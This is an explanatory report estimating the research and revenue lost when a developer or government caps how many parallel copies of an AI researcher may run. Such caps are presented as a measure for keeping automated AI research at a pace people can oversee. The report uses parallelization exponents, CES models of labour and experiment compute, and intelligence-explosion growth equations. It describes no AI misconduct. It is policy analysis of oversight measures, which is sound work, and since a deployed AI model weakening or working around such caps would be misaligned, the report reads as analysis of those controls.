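# The economic value lost by limiting parallel AI researchers

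## What a cap on AI researcher copies limits and how its cost is measured

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work that human researchers and engineers did, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. A trained AI model is a file that a company can load onto as many chips as it can get, so a company with one capable AI researcher can soon run a great many instances, or copies, of it. A cap on copies, set by the developer or a government, limits how many may do AI research at once. It would be meant to keep research at a size and pace that people can still oversee. It would also slow progress, and could mean losing a race to rivals that accept no cap.

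Governments may soon have to weigh the economic loss from a cap on copies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, urges policymakers to find ways to "pace and constrain scale-ups of automated AI R&D". The options it lists include limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, and plans for pausing particular research workloads in data centres. A cap on copies would be a similar option. To show how much the size of the workforce matters, the paper says that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's human researchers were "ten times fewer or slower". But a cap on copies limits the number of researchers, not their speed, and having ten times fewer researchers may be a much smaller loss than having researchers who are ten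 times slower.

### Copies, speed, quality and experiment compute

A developer with automated researchers can vary the number of copies, the serial speed and quality of each copy, and the computing power the copies have for experiments.

Serial speed is how fast one copy works compared with a human researcher. Forecasters usually expect both many copies and high speed. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research organisation Forethought, defines full automation as the point where a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times the labour, with copies and speed each contributing a factor of 30. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, a leading company runs about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the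 end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on "millions of instances" working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

The number of copies and their speed are not interchangeable. One copy at 30 times human speed can do a month of sequential reasoning in a day, but thirty copies at human speed can match that only if the work splits into thirty parts that can be done at the same time. Economists describe how well research splits with a parallelization exponent. At an exponent of 0.4, ten times as many copies produce about 2.5 times as much effective research effort.

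Quality is how good one copy's ideas and judgement are. Chan and colleagues note that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Copies of a single model also tend to be wrong in the same ways. Trammell (2026), an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, suggests in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that quantum mechanics might have advanced more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell expects developers to build more varied AI teams eventually, but says that today's copies are much less diverse than a human team of the same size.

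Experiment compute is the computing power used to test research ideas, as distinct from running the AI researchers who have them. Forethought interviewed five researchers from leading AI companies for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). Its main finding was that experiment compute would probably become a bottleneck once thinking was abundant. If so, the last million copies would spend most of their time waiting for chips, and a cap that excluded them would slow research only a little.

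### Why copies and speed draw on the same chips

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, the hardware loads the model's weights from memory and does the arithmetic. The hardware handles many sequences together in a batch, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* treats the time for each step as the longer of the two. As long as loading takes longer, adding a copy to the batch adds almost no time, but once the arithmetic takes longer, each extra copy slows all the others. A developer that wants fast copies therefore keeps its batches small and leaves some of the chips' arithmetic capacity idle. Running more agents at once raises a system's total output but slows each agent, and Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, built a hardware test around this trade-off.

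*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* gives a rough trade-off between the speed and number of AI researchers. It describes a hypothetical future company that can run a top-level AI researcher at 50 times human speed on about ten H100s (a data-centre chip made by Nvidia), or at human speed on a fifth of one. One fast copy therefore uses as much hardware as fifty slow ones, and would use more if the essay accounted for the efficiency gained by running slowly. The company has 10 million H100s and spends a fifth of its compute on running researchers. These figures imply that it can run 10 million copies at human speed or 200,000 at 50 times human speed.

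Chips freed by a cap can run faster copies, larger models or more experiments, or serve paying customers. The cost of the cap is the value the missing copies would have produced minus the value their chips produce in the best remaining use.

### How many researchers the chips could run

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of a possible AI workforce by dividing the tokens that a developer can generate in a day by the tokens that one researcher-day of work takes. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10¹³ tokens a day. For the divisor they use an AI research benchmark on which models produced 5 × 10⁵ tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours:

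10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researcher-equivalents

That is 20 million. The estimate allows for a tenfold error in the divisor in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025. Epoch AI combined an estimate from OpenAI's chips with one from its message traffic to reach a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. It then divided that total by two estimates of the tokens a worker uses in a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, which makes 80 million workers. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which at eight tasks a day makes 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined median was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000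 to around 300 million. The number also depends heavily on the method, since dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, as some earlier writers did, gives only about 100,000.

Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level AI researchers will cost no more to run than today's systems. If they cost ten times as much, the estimate falls from 20 million to 2 million. They also assume that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on research and none on customers, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Eight hours of a model's output on a benchmark also may not be worth eight hours of an expert's work.

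A more basic problem for a cap on copies is that the 20 million figure measures researcher-days of work per day, which fixes only the product of copies and speed. Epoch AI says in a footnote that it glossed over how fast the systems run. A copy working at human speed around the clock does three eight-hour days of work every 24 hours, so about 7 million such copies would do the work of the 20 million. At fifty times human speed, about 130,000 would be enough. (Both figures are arithmetic from Chan and colleagues' estimate and appear in no source.) A regulator who read "20 million researchers" and capped copies at one million might therefore not limit the amount of research at all.

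Newer counts are larger because they cover more chips. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarce component in AI hardware, to estimate that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to match the weekly hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. This estimate covers all kinds of work across the whole industry and counts hours regardless of quality. Epoch AI put the staff of all frontier AI companies, not all of whom do research, at around 10,000 in 2025. Even 1% of Chan and colleagues' central estimate is twenty times that headcount.

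### Kinds of cap

The possible rules would affect the company with the 10 million H100s differently. The figures in this table are calculated from its exchange rate of fifty slow copies for one fast one.

| Kind of cap | Example | What the company may still run |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | At most 100,000 copies | 100,000 copies at 50 times human speed, on half of its research chips |
| Proportional | A tenth of the copies it could run | 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, or 1 million at human speed |
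| Speed | No copy faster than a person | 10 million copies at human speed |
| Total tokens | A tenth of the tokens it could generate | Any mix that adds up to 1 million human-speed copies |

A proportional cap must specify the speed at which copies are counted. If a one-tenth cap is based on the 10 million slow copies, it allows 1 million copies, so the company can still run all 200,000 of its fast copies. A cap on tokens prevents this because fast copies use up the allowance faster. But it counts a token from a very large model the same as one from a small model, which gives the developer a reason to use its chips for larger models that produce better output.

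An absolute cap gets tighter every year as capacity grows. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold over a year. If a developer's capacity grew at that rate and its cap equaled its capacity at the start, it could use about 22% of its capacity for copies after one year and less than 5% after two. Better software also tightens the cap, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of running language models doubles about every six months. Under a proportional cap, the permitted number of copies grows with capacity, so AI researchers who make AI more efficient to run can increase their own number. An absolute cap prevents that, though better research can still make each copy smarter or faster.

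### When a cap costs nothing

The cost of a cap should be measured against the number of copies a developer would choose to run, which may be far below the number it could run. Without a cap, the developer adds copies until one more would be worth less than the next-best use of the same chips. A cap above that number loses no value, and a cap slightly below it loses very little, because the last copies were barely worth the chips they used. Near the chosen number, the loss grows roughly with the square of the shortfall. The loss becomes large only at lower caps, where each missing copy would have done work that neither faster copies nor more experiments can replace.

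Trammell gives a reason to think that the number of copies developers choose to run could be well below the number they could run. Copies are useful only if they can avoid duplicating one another's plans, learn from each other's results and fit their work together, and he argues that only a finite number can do so productively at any moment. Nobody knows what that number is. It rises as developers get better at coordinating their agents, so a cap that costs nothing this year may be costly later.

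### Slower research, lost lead and lost money

The most direct measure of loss is the retained share, which is the pace of research under the cap divided by the pace without it. Suppose uncapped automated research goes five times as fast as research by humans alone, and the cap cuts this to three times as fast. The retained share is then 60%.

The lead is how far one developer is ahead of another, in months of progress at the human-only pace. In the same example, a capped developer makes 18 months of progress in half a year while an equal rival without a cap makes 30, so it falls 12 months behind. At a steady pace:

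lost lead = research speed-up without the cap × (1 − retained share) × months under the cap

The same 60% leads to a much smaller loss when automation speeds up research less. With a speed-up of 1.5, the loss over half a year is 3.6 months. Lead is measured in months of progress at the human pace, so the capped developer, still working at three times that pace, reaches the rival's old position four calendar months later. At ten times the human pace, as Chan and colleagues note, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks.

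Converting this into money requires estimating what the chips and the lead are worth. In 2025 Epoch AI used a price of $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5. At that price, 10¹³ tokens a day would sell for $100 million, and the tokens for one researcher-day would sell for about $5 (our calculation, which assumes that customers would buy them). A developer could therefore earn revenue immediately from chips freed by a cap, and that revenue must be subtracted from the loss. The lead may be worth much more. According to Li and Bye, leading developers' revenues have recently grown fivefold a year. At that growth rate, if revenue follows capability, a developer four months behind earns about 40% less at any given date.

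How much of that value is permanently lost depends on whether the cap also binds rivals. If it binds every developer equally, no developer overtakes another and the loss is mainly delay. Buyers wait some months longer for the better system, and patients wait longer for the medical cures that Chan and colleagues think rapid AI progress could bring forward by years or decades. If the cap binds only one developer, a rival launches first, and the capped developer loses revenue for as long as the rival keeps its customers. For the economy as a whole, most of that loss is a transfer, since the rival earns what the capped developer does not. Buyers lose only to the extent that the rival's product is worse or more expensive. A company deciding whether to cap itself will consider all the revenue it would lose, including the part that goes to its competitor. A government should mostly care about the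 delay and weigh it against any safety the cap provides.

### Published estimates

There seems to be no published estimate of the value a developer gives up by capping its copies. The closest work asks related questions, such as how fast fully automated research would go or how much more a company gets done with more and faster staff. Trammell writes that the speed at which the ceiling on useful parallel work rises "has barely been studied". He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents one well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The results would show roughly how much progress is lost at each cap, at least for that problem. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would show what a developer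 could gain by moving chips from one use to another. Without such data, any estimate of a cap's cost has to rely on parameters estimated for other purposes.

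## Estimates from simple models of research output

The easiest way to estimate the economic value lost to a cap is to use a formula that relates research output to the number and speed of AI researchers, then lower the number of researchers. Economists have long used similar formulas to relate a field's progress to the number of people working in it. The simplest version describes a single moment and ignores the compounding effect of slower research today producing weaker AI researchers next year.

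### Why speed counts in full and copies do not

Effective labour is the useful research work that all the copies do together in a given time:

effective labour = speed × copies^λ

Here λ is the parallelization exponent, which is 1 if ten times as many copies do ten times the work and lower if they do less.

Speed has no exponent because faster copies can keep the same division of work. Suppose a hundred copies need 30 days for a project, including time spent reading one another's results and waiting for each other. If all of them run ten times as fast, the same steps happen in the same order and the project takes three days.

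Having ten times as many copies usually helps less, partly because they repeat one another's work. Trammell contrasts research, where discovering the same algorithm a second time is worth almost nothing, with ordinary production, where doing the same thing twice yields twice the output. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories running side by side reached given levels of accuracy sooner than a single laboratory, but they did redundant work and cost $280 instead of $92.

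Copies also have to wait for one another. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that must follow one another, even an unlimited number of copies can finish it only about ten times as fast as one. With that share, 10 copies work 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 copies 9.2 times and 1,000 copies 9.9 times. Cutting 1,000 copies to 100 slows the work by 7%, while cutting 100 to 10 slows it by 43%. A formula with one fixed λ doesn't capture this difference. If λ is estimated from teams of ordinary size, the formula probably overstates how much research would slow if a very large workforce were reduced.

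Published models often do not separate the speed of AI researchers from their number. Chan and colleagues, for example, combine everything that AI researchers contribute into one quantity and raise that quantity to the power λ. This matters little when asking whether progress accelerates, but it means that a tenfold cut in speed has exactly the same effect as a tenfold cut in copies.

Distinguishing extra copies from extra speed matters a good deal for forecasts that assume both. In Forethought's benchmark of 30 copies at 30 times human speed, with λ = 0.4, the speed multiplies effective labour by 30, but the copies multiply it by only 3.9. Together they multiply it by 117 instead of 900.

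### What a cut in copies leaves

If a cap leaves a developer with a share c of its copies, running at the same speed as before, the developer keeps c^λ of its effective labour. When labour is the only input to research, it also keeps c^λ of its research output. The percentages below are calculated from this formula and not taken from any source.

| Copies the developer keeps | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
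|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 81% | 76% | 62% | 50% |
| A tenth | 50% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| A hundredth | 25% | 16% | 4% | 1% |
| A thousandth | 13% | 6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

To halve effective labour, a regulator would have to remove 82% of the copies at λ = 0.4, but only half at λ = 1.

Published values of λ differ widely. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the economy, starts from a value of 0.4 for the chess program Stockfish, while Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research and get 1.4. A value above 1 would mean that researchers help one another more than they hinder one another. At 1.4, a tenfold cut in parallel researchers would leave only 4% of the effective labour. But Chan and colleagues warn that their data come from years when computing power also grew fast, which may have inflated the measured returns to research.

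### Fewer copies or slower copies

A developer's daily output of tokens is proportional to the number of copies times their speed, so the developer can cut tokens tenfold by running fewer copies or by slowing them down. Running a tenth of the copies at full speed keeps 40% of the developer's effective labour at λ = 0.4, while running all of them at a tenth of the speed keeps 10% at any λ. Removing copies leaves five times as much effective labour as slowing them down at λ = 0.3, four times as much at 0.4, twice as much at 0.7, and the same amount only at 1.

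Running a tenth as many copies, or running them at a tenth of the speed, leaves supervisors a tenth as many tokens to check. Slowing the copies also gives people ten times as long to notice and stop a bad decision, a benefit the formula leaves out. Capping the number of copies loses less research output for the same reduction in tokens, but whether it is also safer depends on whether supervisors are short of time or of staff.

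A speed limit has a different effect if the developer may use the freed chips to run more copies. The hypothetical company with 10 million H100s can run either 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed or 10 million at human speed. At any λ below 1, it should choose the faster copies, which provide about ten times as much effective labour at λ = 0.4. The next table, again plain arithmetic, shows how much of that labour would remain under three rules, assuming the chips can run copies at no more than 50 times human speed.

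| Rule | What the company would run | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 100,000 copies | 100,000 copies at 50 times human speed | 76% | 62% | 50% |
| A tenth of its tokens | 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| No copy faster than a person | 10 million copies at human speed | 10% | 31% | 100% |

If research can be split perfectly among parallel copies (λ = 1), the speed limit doesn't reduce output, because fifty slow copies can replace each fast one. If λ is below about 0.63, the speed limit reduces output more than a tenfold cut in tokens would.

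### Running the remaining copies faster

Suppose a capped developer keeps a tenth of its copies and uses the spare chips to run the remaining copies twice as fast. At λ = 0.4, it retains about 80% of its effective labour while generating a fifth as many tokens. To make up the whole loss, the copies would have to run at 2.5 times their original speed at λ = 0.4, five times at λ = 0.7, and ten times at λ = 1.

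But if extra speed were that useful and easy to get, the developer would have traded copies for it before the cap. At λ = 0.4, that trade raises output as long as doubling the speed takes less than 5.7 times as many chips per copy (2 to the power 1/0.4). Once a developer has made every such trade, the next doubling will take more than 5.7 times as many. Removing nine copies in ten leaves ten times as many chips for each remaining copy, so the developer can reach the 80% if doubling the speed takes between 5.7 and 10 times as many chips per copy. If more hardware can't make the copies faster, the developer stays at 40%.

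The hardware does impose a limit somewhere. Smaller batches make copies faster, but a batch cannot hold less than one copy.

Experiments also limit the benefit of speed. Trammell points out that some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. Chan and colleagues write that frontier training runs can take three months or more. If a copy spends half an hour planning an experiment that then runs for a day, doubling the copy's speed saves 15 minutes. In such work, doubling speed does not double output, and the 80% figure is too optimistic.

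The copies could instead use the waiting time to think more. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, ran Anthropic's Opus 5.0 with four different amounts of thinking. In the most demanding set-up, the model had to keep generating tokens during an experiment until it reached 200,000 or the experiment finished. More thinking raised the model's compute multiplier, which expresses research gains as an equivalent increase in computing power. With the most thinking, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the newer Opus 5.5, although the total cost was 42% higher. A capped developer could therefore get more out of each copy even when waiting for experiments limits the speed of research. Some forecasts leave this option out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, assumes that developers use growing capacity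 to run more copies and not to give each copy more computation.

### Experiment compute as a second input

The calculations above treat labour as the only input to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds experiment compute as a separate input. The loss from capping copies then depends on how easily labour and experiments can replace each other. Researchers with plenty of time can reduce the compute they need by designing better tests, dropping weak ideas early and working at a smaller scale. Sceptics answer that researchers eventually have to test an idea on many chips to find out whether it works.

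Economists usually describe such a pair of inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly a company shifts from one input to the other when their prices change. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same output at the lowest cost will use 2% more compute per researcher. "Constant" means that σ stays the same however lopsided the mix becomes. The function is:

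research effort = [γ × compute^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × labour^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here γ sets how much compute counts relative to labour. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding labour to a fixed stock of compute brings research closer to a maximum pace it cannot exceed. When σ is exactly 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), there is no maximum, but each doubling of labour raises the pace by the same modest percentage.

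Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much unlimited AI labour could speed up AI software progress for several values of σ, giving labour and compute equal weight. With a σ of about 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 for US manufacturing, progress could be at most about six times as fast as today. With a σ of 0.83, the maximum is about 32 times. Forethought considers any maximum below ten implausible, because AI researchers can save compute in many ways that aren't available to a factory, and it expects σ to lie between 0.83 and 1.

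### Opposite estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at the companies that do the research. They collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations in all, each covering one company in one year. For every observation they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the rental price of chips and the compute that the company used for research. If companies keep their costs down, the ratio of compute to staff should follow relative prices:

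ln(compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The baseline version measures compute as raw computing power. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research spending rose. The estimated σ is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

The other version counts the near-frontier experiments that a company's research compute could support, meaning test runs as large as its biggest training runs. As models grew, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet spending shifted towards experiments, as happens when companies cannot replace experiments with staff. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number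 of experiments grows with them.

Whitfill and Wu got similar results when they left out 2024, used only the years since 2020 or looked at DeepMind alone. However, when they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from the baseline of 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes.

The data are thin. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year. This fixes the number of frontier experiments at the same value throughout the data, and they acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot. Their headcounts also mix researchers with sales and operations staff. The study assumes that AI systems did no research work before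 2025, so it measures how well human researchers can replace compute.

Neither version is clearly better. The baseline uses more reliable data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the answer. Forethought gives a reason to doubt that near-frontier experiments are essential. For a decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell, yet algorithms kept improving. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, but that such experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

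Later papers have not settled the question. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* calls Whitfill and Wu's estimates "wildly different" and objects that a CES function describes only one period and omits the effect of accumulated ideas on later research. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and ask for more data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says that experiment compute may be a strong complement to labour, but does not model this bottleneck.

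For a cap on copies, the disagreement makes a large difference. Suppose automation has raised effective labour to 100 times today's level while experiment compute has not grown, and a cap then removes nine copies in ten. At λ = 0.4, effective labour falls from 100 to 40 times today's level. With Forethought's equal weights, the CES function gives these results, which are arithmetic and not published estimates:

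| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed-up without the cap | Research speed-up with the cap | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (close to Whitfill and Wu's estimate with frontier experiments) | none | none | 100% |
| 0.71 (about the value for US manufacturing) | 3.9 times | 3.4 times | 86% |
| 0.83 (low end of Forethought's range) | 6.0 times | 4.5 times | 76% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 times | 6.3 times | 63% |
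| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's baseline) | 35 times | 15 times | 43% |

Limiting the number of parallel AI researchers loses little economic value exactly when automating research would achieve little. A developer that expects a million copies of its AI to transform research must therefore also expect a cap to cause a significant loss.

Forethought also objects that economists' estimates of σ measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them faster or smarter. It expects a shortage of compute to limit gains from speed and intelligence less than gains from adding workers. This is a good reason to distrust the estimates when forecasting how fast AI could improve, but the objection is much weaker for a cap on copies, because the cap limits the number of workers.

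Studies over longer periods tend to find higher values of σ, possibly because companies need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. If so, the value lost to a cap might be small just after automation and larger once developers had learned to use their extra labour. Forethought thinks that fast AI researchers could complete this reorganisation within days or weeks.

### The labour weight

The labour weight, α, is the percentage by which research progress rises when effective labour rises by 1% and experiment compute stays fixed. If it stays constant, as in the Cobb-Douglas case, the retained share becomes:

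retained share = c^(λ × α)

A labour weight below 1 therefore shrinks the loss in the same way as a lower λ. (Whitfill and Wu apply λ to labour and compute together, but in the Cobb-Douglas case a cap on copies costs the same either way.)

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate a labour weight of about a third. They infer it from spending shares, because a company in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to what that input contributes. They guess that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of research spending, which leaves 25% to 41% for labour. At a weight of a third and λ = 0.4, a developer that loses 90% of its copies keeps 74% of its research pace, compared with 40% when labour is the only input.

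The true weight could be higher. If companies already account for extra researchers duplicating work, they hire fewer of them, and the labour share of spending understates the value of effective labour. At λ = 0.4, a labour share of a third would then correspond to a weight of about 0.56. Companies that cannot find enough experienced researchers, or that buy chips for later use, also spend less on labour than its contribution justifies.

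Automation would also change the labour weight, unless σ is 1. In the example with a σ of 0.71, the weight starts at a half and falls to about 0.14 once effective labour has grown a hundredfold. With a σ of 2.58, it rises to 0.94. Today's budgets for human researchers are therefore a poor guide to the weight at a company full of AI researchers, where most of the labour cost is chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider the division of companies' research spending one of the biggest unknowns.

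### Moving the freed chips to experiments

How much a capped developer gains by moving freed chips to experiments depends on how many chips the copies were using. If one more chip would have added equally to progress in either use before the cap, the copies' share of the research chips in the Cobb-Douglas case was:

λα ÷ (λα + 1 − α)

With λ = 0.4 and a labour weight of a third, copies use a sixth of the research chips and experiments use the other five-sixths. Removing 90% of the copies frees 15% of all research chips, which raises experiment compute by 18% and the pace of research by about 12%. This raises the retained share from 74% to 82%. The table shows the same calculation for other values, with a cap that removes 90% of the copies and leaves the speed of the rest unchanged. All the figures are calculated from the formulas above.

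| Labour weight and use of the freed chips | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is the only input | 50% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Weight of a half, chips idle | 71% | 63% | 45% | 32% |
| Weight of a half, chips used for experiments | 80% | 74% | 57% | 44% |
| Weight of a third, chips idle | 79% | 74% | 58% | 46% |
| Weight of a third, chips used for experiments | 86% | 82% | 70% | 59% |

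The labour weight matters more here than the freed chips. Moving from a model with labour alone to one with a labour weight of a third nearly doubles the retained share at λ = 0.4, while reassigning the freed chips adds another eight percentage points. Reassignment helps more at high values of λ, because a developer whose copies work well together will have given them more of its hardware and so gets more of it back.

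Even these gains may be somewhat too high. In the formula, 18% more experiment compute yields 18% more useful experiments, but experiments can duplicate one another, as researchers can, and the most informative ones may have to run in sequence. Fewer copies also means less thought about which experiments to run. The formula makes this loss the same in proportion for a mild cap as for a drastic one, which is less plausible the tighter the cap. A developer with hundreds of thousands of copies could probably lose most of them and still plan its experiments well, but at some point it would have too few ideas to keep its chips busy.

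## Estimates from models with feedback or a ceiling on parallel work

Formulas that describe a single moment leave out feedback, the main reason to expect automated research to go fast. AI researchers improve AI software, and better software lets a developer run more or better AI researchers on the same chips. A cap on copies interrupts this feedback, so a loss that starts small can grow every month. The eventual loss depends on whether the feedback is strong enough to accelerate research, how much of the feedback depends on running more copies, and how many copies can usefully work at once.

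### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues describe progress in AI software with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, E is the effective research workforce, λ is the parallelization exponent and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the pace of progress, which is the proportional growth rate of A:

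pace = E^λ ÷ A^β

With a fixed workforce, each doubling of A divides the pace by 2^β, so a β of 1 halves it.

After full automation, the workforce consists of AI copies. Halving the computing power each copy needs lets the same chips run twice as many copies, so E grows in proportion to A and the pace becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Economists usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. If r is below 1 and the number of chips stays the same, progress gradually slows.

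Chan and colleagues combine their average λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01, averaged over the same three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of training. The pace has to rise tenfold over about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

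4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The doublings shorten quickly, with the fifth taking about six weeks and the ninth about two. If the equation held indefinitely, A would become infinite after 19 months, which Chan and colleagues agree is impossible. They also warn that economists have tested such models only on fields growing by a few percent a year. The evidence for acceleration is uncertain too, since the 90% intervals for r extend below 1 in two of the three fields.

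The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. If λ were 0.4 and r stayed at 1.39, β would be 0.29, and the pace would take about four and a half years to rise tenfold. (This figure, like those for caps below, is arithmetic from the equation and appears in no source.)

### How caps change the path

Under a proportional cap, E still grows in proportion to A, but a developer limited to a share c of its copies progresses only c^λ times as fast at every level of A as it would without the cap. Progress still accelerates, but every doubling, and therefore the whole path, takes 1/c^λ times as long. With Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40, halving the copies lengthens the path from 17 months to 45, and allowing only a tenth of them lengthens it 25-fold, to 36 years. With a λ of 0.4, the one-tenth cap lengthens the path only 2.5-fold.

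An absolute cap at the starting number of copies costs nothing on the first day. If better software can only add copies, and not improve them, E then stays fixed while ideas get harder to find. Setting A to 1 at the start and writing g for the starting pace, the equation becomes:

dA/dt = g × A^(1−β)

Its solution is A^β = 1 + βgt, where t is the time in months. Since the pace is g ÷ A^β, this gives:

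pace ÷ starting pace = 1 ÷ (1 + βgt)

The value of g has to be 0.135 a month for the first uncapped doubling to take 4.5 months. After 17 months, the capped pace is 1 ÷ (1 + 1.01 × 0.135 × 17), or 30% of its starting value. Taking g directly from today's doubling time gives 0.154 a month and a capped pace of 27%, but with that g the uncapped path would reach infinity by month 17. The lower g therefore gives a fairer comparison.

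The table shows how long software takes to improve by a given factor, with λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and a constant number of chips.

| Improvement in software | No cap | Half of the copies | A tenth of the copies | Fixed at the starting number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 months | 12 months | 9 years | 7 months |
| 4 times | 8 months | 21 months | 17 years | 22 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 30 months | 24 years | 6 years |
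| 100 times | 16 months | 42 months | 33 years | 63 years |

At first, the absolute cap slows progress much less than either proportional cap. It slows progress more than halving the copies does by the time software has improved fourfold, and more than removing nine-tenths of them does at some point between tenfold and a hundredfold improvement. By the time the uncapped developer works at ten times its starting pace, it has completed 8.5 software doublings, while the developer with the absolute cap has completed only 1.7. At today's rate of software progress, that difference is a lead of about 31 months.

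These losses are close to the worst case because they are based on a λ well above 1. With a λ of 0.4 and the same r, the uncapped pace after 17 months is only 1.4 times its starting value, and an absolute cap still leaves 58%.

An absolute cap at the starting number of copies slows research because it acts like a permanent hiring freeze. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and part of that growth has gone into keeping progress steady as ideas became harder to find.

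### Better copies instead of more copies

The main objection to this calculation is that a cap on copies does not limit their quality. Chan and colleagues consider a second case in which software progress makes AI researchers more capable rather than more numerous. If effective labour still rises in proportion to A, which they call a "potentially questionable" assumption, the growth equation is the same. An absolute cap would then not slow the acceleration, because the developer was not going to add copies anyway.

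Real software progress probably makes the copies both better and cheaper to run. Suppose a share q of each proportional gain in software makes them better and the rest makes them cheaper. Under an absolute cap, E grows as A^q and the pace is proportional to A^(qλ−β). Progress still accelerates if q is greater than β/λ, which is 1/r, or 72% at Chan and colleagues' values. The results below are again arithmetic from their equation.

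| Share of software gains that makes copies better | Pace after 17 months under an absolute cap, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| A quarter | 40% |
| Half | 58% |
| 72% | 100% |
| All | about 10 times |

There are few estimates of this share. Forethought cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who estimates that a million-fold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) might provide a thousand times as many copies that think four times as fast and are significantly more capable. A thousandfold increase is half of a million-fold one in orders of magnitude, so roughly half of the gain would come from having more copies. If the other half raises effective labour equally well, an absolute cap leaves 58% of the starting pace. At a λ of 0.4, a thousand times as many copies would provide only 16 times the effective labour, and faster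 and better copies would account for more of the total.

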